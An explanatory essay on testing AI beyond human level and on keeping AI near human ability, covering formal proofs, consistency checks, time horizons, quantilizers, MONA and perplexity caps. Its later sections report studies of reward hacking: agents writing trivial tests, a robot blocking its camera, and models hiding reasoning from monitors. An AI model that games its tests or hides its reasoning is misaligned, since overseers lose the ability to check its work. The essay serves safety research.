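In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks each step. Neither the program nor the person running it needs to be cleverer than whoever wrote the proof.

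Until recently, writing formal proofs took too long for this to be a practical test. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

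*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates the time saved in formalising a 166-page OpenAI paper. An old rule of thumb is that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the paper would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI verified its proof in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but the difference would still be huge with a much smaller factor.

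Such checks matter because a model can write hundreds of papers faster than any group of experts can carefully read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematical problems it had given to an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

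About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only papers with a complete Lean certificate and give a figure of 42 per cent. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some results without formal proofs "could have issues".

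OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. None of the three had Lean code, but that alone is weak evidence for formal checking, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

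A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that it is the statement they wanted. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample to the statement, and no proof of it would pass. Contradictory assumptions are a more dangerous mistake, because any conclusion follows from them and the checker will accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem.

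The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that every main theorem was proved in Lean, so a reader who assumed this because the results came with Lean code would have misread the release.

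Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked some of the hardest ones. The author also ran out of memory trying to run the code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. The checking software can also have faults, and Lean's creator published an account of one in August 2026.

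These tasks take much less work than following a proof that no human wrote. Verification by a program also lets researchers compare systems without human graders. Lean runs a public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, where a program verifies every submission, and Axiom's prover leads with 264 solved. But this method covers only questions that someone can state in a formal language, which excludes most of law, medicine and politics.

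### Contradictions without an answer key

If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage, even someone who knows nothing about football can tell that at least one forecast is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the system all of them, and checks whether its answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one answer must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

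They tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should leave its rating almost the same. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
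|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but a beginner could recognise them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. Once Black had played it, Leela put the chance at zero. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing. As with the Go programs that lost to a simple trick, the engine's average strength was a poor predictor of how bad its worst mistakes would be.

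The same approach works on subjects where nobody knows the correct answers. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history.

Newer versions of the test measure how large a contradiction is. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), an imaginary gambler bets against a model's forecasts. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, which is possible only if the forecasts contradict one another. The score is the largest profit the gambler can guarantee per unit staked.

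In one case, a model forecast a share's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a 40.00 per cent chance of a return between −1 and 0, a 38.33 per cent chance of one between 0 and 1, and an 81.67 per cent chance of one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33 per cent. A gambler who bets a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one makes a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 units, whatever the return, because the payouts cancel out.

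Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, asking each question in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, but the models ranked similarly on both measures (correlation 0.91), so consistency is a useful early sign of which forecaster to trust. However, small changes in the question had large effects. Giving the main model a news headline about the company made its forecasts significantly less consistent.

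A system can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster that is certain every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow never contradicts itself. Forcing answers to agree can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of a statement and its opposite, but fell by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases.

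A developer who trains on the test should therefore check accuracy separately. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained a small model to forecast, not to be consistent, yet its contradictions, measured by the profit a gambler could make from them, fell by 15 per cent on questions that resolve as late as 2028. However, the model got worse at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent.

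### Professionals' work as the comparison

Most professional work cannot be checked with a proof or an exact logical relation. The obvious alternative is to compare the system's work with a professional's and judge which is better.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied a finished example of each. Other members of the profession then compared that example with a model's version without being told which was which. In the first results, graders rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

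Comparing two documents is easier than giving one a mark out of ten, and hiding their origin prevents graders from favouring their own profession. But human graders can still prefer a brief with a subtle legal error that most lawyers would miss, and those in the study agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. The score is also of little use for distinguishing between systems above a certain level, because a system slightly better than every professional and one vastly better would both win nearly every comparison.

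### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and estimated the task length at which each agent would succeed half the time. They called this length the agent's time horizon. The agent may finish a task of that length much sooner than a person would.

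The method fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 10 hours and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks, which makes *k* about 0.86. It would then succeed on 88 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 40-hour tasks. A 10-hour horizon is therefore a long way from being able to replace someone for 10 hours.

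A scale in hours has no upper limit, unlike a percentage, and most people understand it. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

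The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. When an agent completes nearly everything, there are few failures to show where the curve drops, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. Longer tasks would help, but timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks (160 working hours each) would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. The next model could be released before the tests are ready.

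A program also has to be able to score the tasks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes they reviewed, all of which had passed automated tests. A change can pass every test and still be badly written or break something the tests do not cover.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One likely cause is that open-ended work has nothing like a proof checker to supply rewards easily and reliably. Rapid growth in AI's time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of equally rapid progress in, say, running a charity. Progress on open-ended work is also harder to measure, because its graders are the least reliable.

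### Rating systems against one another

Researchers can drop the human comparison altogether and rank systems by how often they beat one another. On the Elo scale used in chess, the expected score of the stronger player is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent. These ratings can keep rising however far the systems get beyond people.

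Head-to-head ratings work best when the rules decide who won, as in chess. On LMArena, a public website that ranks chatbots, users compare two answers to their own question and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings therefore have no fixed maximum, but they still depend on users who can be persuaded by a confident wrong answer. They are also relative, so if every system on the list shares a fault, such as inventing legal cases, none of them will lose points for it.

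Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had random rating errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated one would typically be overrated by about 20 points.

### Whether people should be the yardstick at all

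The difficulty of these tests has led some researchers to argue that human level is the wrong standard. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject human performance as "the natural reference point for progress". They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks needed for survival, and that people overlook this narrowness because they cannot see what they are unable to do. They consider Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer program plays far better.

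One proposal is to measure how quickly a system learns new skills, including useful ones that no human has. This would avoid an endless list of tests for individual abilities. It would also favour specialised systems, since a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that human brains are general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, and neither shows which measure is most useful.

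Speed of learning is also difficult to measure. A tester has to decide what level of skill counts as having learned a task, and human performance is often the obvious choice. A system may also seem to learn a task in minutes because similar examples were in its training data. The proposal's own definition requires a system to be able to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", so human performance is still the floor, although it no longer sets the scale. The proposal also leaves open how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

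Kulveit and colleagues instead object that tests of AI against people steer developers towards replacing workers. They would rather measure how much people achieve with a system's help. They suggest starting with real faults in open-source software and comparing how well four groups fix them: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would count the faults each group fixes, record how often people rightly accept or overrule the AI, and test whether people's unaided skill improves or declines.

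Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use cheap tests of AI alone for early screening, simulated people while refining a design, and real participants only for systems close to release. They warn that simulated users probably show less bias, tiredness and variety than real people do. They also accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself.

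Testing human-AI teams is the right approach where people will keep working with the system, but it does not solve the problem of judging superhuman answers. If the AI contributes a step that its partner cannot follow, someone still has to check whether the team's answer is right.

A third view, which Romero and colleagues share, is that we should keep human scales because the people who decide how to use AI understand them. Lawmakers in particular need such comparisons. Regulators can enforce Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, while a rule about how quickly a car's software learns would not help passengers judge whether the car was safe.

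These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a machine needs to know which is better for its patients, even if both are poor by some absolute standard. A researcher tracking progress in chess engines learns nothing from another engine beating Carlsen. Human performance remains a useful reference point wherever a person is the realistic alternative, but it stops being a useful measure of progress once every system is well above it.

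### Choosing a test for three tasks

Suppose a company wants to know whether a system has solved an open problem in mathematics. Before the system begins, a mathematician should write the formal statement, using definitions from an established library where possible, and a second mathematician should look for missing cases and contradictory assumptions. The system then supplies a formal proof, and the company runs a proof checker on its own machine. This way, the experts review a page of definitions instead of 200 pages of argument. If the subject is too new to have reliable definitions, the company can ask experts in the field to review the proof, which OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives as the realistic alternative for research-level work.

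No program can decide whether a legal brief is persuasive and sound, but a program can check whether every cited case exists and every quotation is accurate. Experienced lawyers should then compare the briefs that pass with briefs by other lawyers on the same case, without knowing who wrote each one. Winning in court is a poor measure of a brief's quality, because a weak case can lose even with a good brief.

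The company should also test the graders by planting errors in some of the briefs. If the graders find 12 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 60 per cent. If they also find 9 real errors, the briefs probably contain about 15 (9/0.6), of which the graders missed 6. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. A system that is good at sounding right may make subtler mistakes, so 15 is more likely to be too low than too high. Giving each grader an opposing lawyer's written attack on the brief would help them find more.

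Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until 2036, so the company should begin by checking whether the system's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the system gives a new technology a 30 per cent chance of arriving within five years, and a 20 per cent chance of arriving in the following five if it has not arrived by then. The chance of its arriving within ten years must be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44 per cent. If the system gives 60 per cent when asked for the ten-year chance directly in a separate session, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

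A system that passes should then forecast several hundred events that will be decided within a year, alongside experienced human forecasters and a simple rule, such as assuming that events will happen as often as they did in the past. Beating both would be good evidence of skill over a year but weaker evidence of skill over ten, since slow changes matter more over a decade. The company should record the ten-year forecast now, with the exact conditions for counting it as right, and have the system update it every year. Large swings without important news would be another reason to put little trust in the original forecast.

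## Keeping AI near human ability or human behaviour on purpose

If people can't reliably judge systems that outperform them, developers can try to limit a system's behaviour to things people might do, or keep it from becoming much more capable than people.

An AI system can be limited to human ability without being limited to human behaviour, and vice versa. Versions of the chess engine Stockfish weakened enough for amateurs to beat often play moves that people wouldn't. A system that always carried out the best plan a person might think of would behave in familiar ways but outperform almost everyone, because nobody thinks of their best plan every time.

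### Choosing among the better human plans

A system that maximises a goal may sacrifice anything the goal leaves out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market that ignores whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed a less extreme design called a quantilizer.

A quantilizer ranks the things people would do by their expected usefulness for the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. With *q* = 0.01, a trading system could generate 1,000 plans from an imitation of human traders, score them and pick one at random from the top ten.

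The random draw limits how often the system chooses a disastrous plan. Suppose one human plan in a million would crash the market. A batch of 1,000 plans contains 0.001 such plans on average. Even if a disastrous plan always scores in the top ten, the system has a one-in-ten chance of drawing it. The risk is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the human risk.

In general, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*, so

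expected harm ≤ expected harm of ordinary human behaviour / *q*

Nobody has to list the possible harms in advance for this to hold. People only have to cause them rarely.

A KL penalty gives much weaker protection against any single action than a quantilizer does, because it measures an average over everything the policy does. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL penalty of log(1/*q*), or about 4.6, before multiplying by λ. A different policy could have the same penalty and take a one-in-a-million action 38 per cent of the time, if it deviated only by taking that action more often.

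| *q* | KL penalty | Quantilizer's highest chance of a one-in-a-million action | Highest chance for any policy with the same KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

Quantilizers limit brilliant actions as strictly as terrible ones. The network trained on human Go games gave AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 based on this network would play the move at most 1 per cent of the time.

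The protection also weakens when a system acts often. If 1,000 copies each carry out one plan with a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10 per cent.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on whether it ranks whole plans or single steps. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, each of which people take one time in 1,000, so people would cause it once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans might raise this at most a hundredfold, to one in 10 million. If it ranks each step separately, it could take each one 10 per cent of the time and complete all three once in 1,000 attempts.

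### When the copy of people is imperfect

Quantilizers and KL penalties both depend on an estimate of what people would do, and developers can only get one from a model trained to imitate people. Suppose people never take some action, but the model had too little training data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may then take that action 1 per cent of the time.

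In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. An imitator that has never seen people in a given situation has to allow for many things they might do. If it reasons well, it will be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. An agent trained for reward can then look for a simple behaviour that scores highly and switch to it.

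The agent can switch behaviour with only a small KL penalty. If a 20-bit computer program could describe the new behaviour, an imitator that favours simple explanations might give it a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. Switching then adds about 14 (20 × log 2) to the penalty. After that, the imitator gives a high probability to the behaviour continuing, so continuing adds almost nothing.

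Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealised imitator that considers every explanation a computer could run. After an event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward with a limited KL penalty. The limit on the penalty does not depend directly on how many human examples the imitator has seen. More examples help only by making the events that have not yet happened more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

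The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They also used Mixtral as the anchor, and capped the agent's total KL penalty for each conversation.

With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its allowance in the first few turns, after which staying silent used little more. With a cap of 10, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and preferred the original model to the agent with a cap of 20 in 88.7 per cent of pairs, and to the agent with a cap of 10 in 84.7 per cent.

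Under a cap of 10, the agent stayed close to the imitation of teachers but moved further from real teachers. The cap roughly corresponds to behaviour that the anchor would produce once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰), which sounds strict, but the researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

The experiment supports only part of the argument, because a silent teacher does little damage and Mixtral is far from the idealised imitator in the proof. It does show that a small KL penalty is poor evidence that a system behaves like a person. A low average penalty per word is also poor evidence, since longer conversations with the same cap on the total penalty had at least as large a share of silent replies.

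Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious way to keep an agent close to human behaviour. The agent uses several plausible models of what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 5, 2 and 0 per cent, the lowest is 0, so the agent treats the action as forbidden. When the models differ so much that the lowest probabilities for all the actions add up to very little, the agent asks a person for help.

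In theory, an agent that stays close to this anchor is very likely to be at least as close to real people. However, nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model, and the agent needs someone available to answer its questions. The researchers expect "decently-superhuman performance" from such an agent, but accept that it could lose some of its potential by avoiding radically inhuman behaviour.

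### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

A developer can also change the time horizon over which an AI is trained to maximize reward. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary training on outcomes credits each step for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn a first step whose only use is to make later rewards easier to collect. MONA bases each step's credit on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, not on what actually happens later.

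For example, a programming agent might write tests for a program and then write the program itself. Suppose it passes strict tests 60 per cent of the time and trivial ones 95 per cent. Ordinary training rewards it for writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them. It depends on an overseer's rating, so if the overseer rates strict tests at 0.8 and trivial ones at 0.2, the agent learns to write strict tests.

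Farquhar and colleagues tried a programming task of this kind, and ordinary training did teach the model to write tests that were too easy. In a second task, a language model prepared loan applications for a later decision and was supposed to leave out a sensitive detail about the applicant. Ordinary training taught it to hide the detail in its text, because the reward favoured decisions that used that detail. In a third, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it learned to block the camera watching it so that it could push in more. MONA prevented all three tricks without the overseer having to recognise them as tricks.

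MONA's drawback is that the agent relies on the overseer for foresight. In the programming task, this lowered the agent's reward but improved its programs. In Go, it might prevent an agent from learning to play AlphaGo's move 37. An overseer who thought the move was a mistake would have rated it poorly, and the eventual win would not have corrected that rating.

Developers can soften this by training the agent on outcomes a few steps ahead, but that risks bringing back multi-step tricks. MONA also does not stop the agent from cheating within a single step, for example by making a bad step look good. *MONA* treats this as the easier problem, which is plausible when the overseer can inspect the step, but less so if the agent is much better at persuading than the overseer is at checking. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about agents that work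 for days.

### Reasoning that people can read

An overseer can judge a step more easily if the system explains it in ordinary language. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that training on results alone can make such explanations harder to follow. Its model R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for using the right format, without first training it on human examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages.

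For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began training with several thousand readable examples. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If the question was in English and 90 of 100 words in the reasoning were English, the reward was 0.9. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people preferred the result.

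R1 shows that a developer can make a model's reasoning readable with little loss of performance. But the reward measures only which language the reasoning is written in, not whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models hints and looked for cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and R1's in 39 per cent.

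Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers who want honest reasoning should therefore be very careful about rewarding its content, though rewarding a model for keeping to one language is much less risky than rewarding it for sounding innocent.

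### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

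This would be a ceiling on ability, but it would be above human level and rise over time. OpenAI suggests measuring it by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss, the same loss that imitation learning minimises. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

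Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days earlier. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2), but does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models to get worse. Companies would therefore stop at a first limit until they reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' reasoning.

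Constantin says that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a commentary with the same title as their essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a starting point for negotiation, but the proposal does not yet restrict anyone because it does not say what the limit is.

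### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomes the idea of shared limits and publishes Anthropic's own figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But loss misses everything a model learns afterwards from rewards.

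OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. A minimum allowed loss could therefore have ruled out GPT-4.5 while permitting o3, the more capable model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own figures also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

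In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time at 52 per cent of the rate of the best models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If this held for the leading companies, a year under a cap would bring about as much progress as six months without one. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and companies under a cap would probably work harder on the later stages of training, which would shorten the delay.

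Kaplan thinks this shift could also make AI more dangerous. Training on rewards can teach models to exploit faults in the tasks, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A cap that pushed companies towards more of this training might slow progress but make models behave worse.

He also argues that companies could easily cheat the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because its loss there is −log(0), but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in method.

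Honest companies would also have trouble comparing results, because their models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one in four. The first keeps the word as one piece and has a perplexity of 4. The second splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of one in two and has a perplexity of 2, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove much of this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble such a set fairly easily.

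Kaplan wants companies to track not only loss but also how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are harder to measure, but they are much closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit with an independent referee, because companies could improve an imperfect standard once they had agreed to it.

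### Where human level is

Limiting how far AI may exceed people requires an estimate of human ability, and perplexity, which measures how well a person or model predicts the next token in a text, is an odd way to get one. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3, which was far below them at most other things. A limit set at human-level perplexity would therefore have banned systems that could barely hold a conversation.

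Overall measures of AI ability are hard to use as limits because AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. Suppose a system is as good as an average professional at nine kinds of work and a hundred times better at breaking into computers. Its average score could be acceptable under one formula and far too high under another, and a regulator couldn't judge from either score whether the system was dangerous. Allie could play at its opponent's level because chess has one rating that covers the whole game. General-purpose AI has no such rating, so separate limits on a few dangerous abilities are more practical than one limit on intelligence.

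Even those limits would be hard to set in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A company may therefore discover a dangerous ability only after training the model that has it.

### Time for safeguards, at a price

Limiting AI systems' ability gives researchers time to learn how to monitor and control existing systems. Kaplan's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Without human oversight, a fault in one system could carry over to the next before anyone found it.

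Keeping AI near human ability means people go without whatever more capable systems would have done for them in the meantime. OpenAI says AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. A company that slows down alone also risks losing its lead to a less careful one, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules.

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expect that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will need AI systems that can test ideas and find mistakes. If so, a low limit on AI ability would slow some of the research it was meant to allow time for. Altman and Pachocki still want an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced systems when safety work needs time to catch up.

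A limit may also lead to faster progress if it later fails, because companies would keep finding better training methods while it was in force and could then apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. They would also prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods.

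The argument resembles the one for releasing driverless cars early because people die during the wait for a better car. But a fault in an early car kills a few people before the company withdraws it, whereas people might be unable to correct the mistake if a highly capable system escaped human control. This difference is a good reason to accept a harmful delay for the most capable general systems, but a much weaker reason to hold back a program that only reads mammograms, however far it surpasses radiologists.

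### Copying people's faults

Keeping a system's behaviour close to human behaviour would not necessarily make it safe, because people lie, take bribes and roll through stop signs. The Diplomacy program Cicero seems to have learned from human players to make excuses for its silences. A quantilizer can also make a human fault more common. Suppose 1 per cent of human salespeople's pitches mislead the customer, and those pitches sell best. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent of pitches by sales (*q* = 0.01) could then mislead every customer it meets.

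Human institutions also rely on people's limits. A dishonest employee can send only so many letters in a day and may lose heart or get caught. Thousands of copies of a system that behaved like that employee could run without stopping, and all of them would act dishonestly in the same situations.

Developers can choose better people to copy, as the Dutch vehicle authority did when it defined a careful driver as someone fit to train as a driving examiner. But careful people are rarer and get into fewer bad situations, so their records contain fewer examples of how to handle such situations. An imitator trained only on those records would have to guess more often, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit its guesses.
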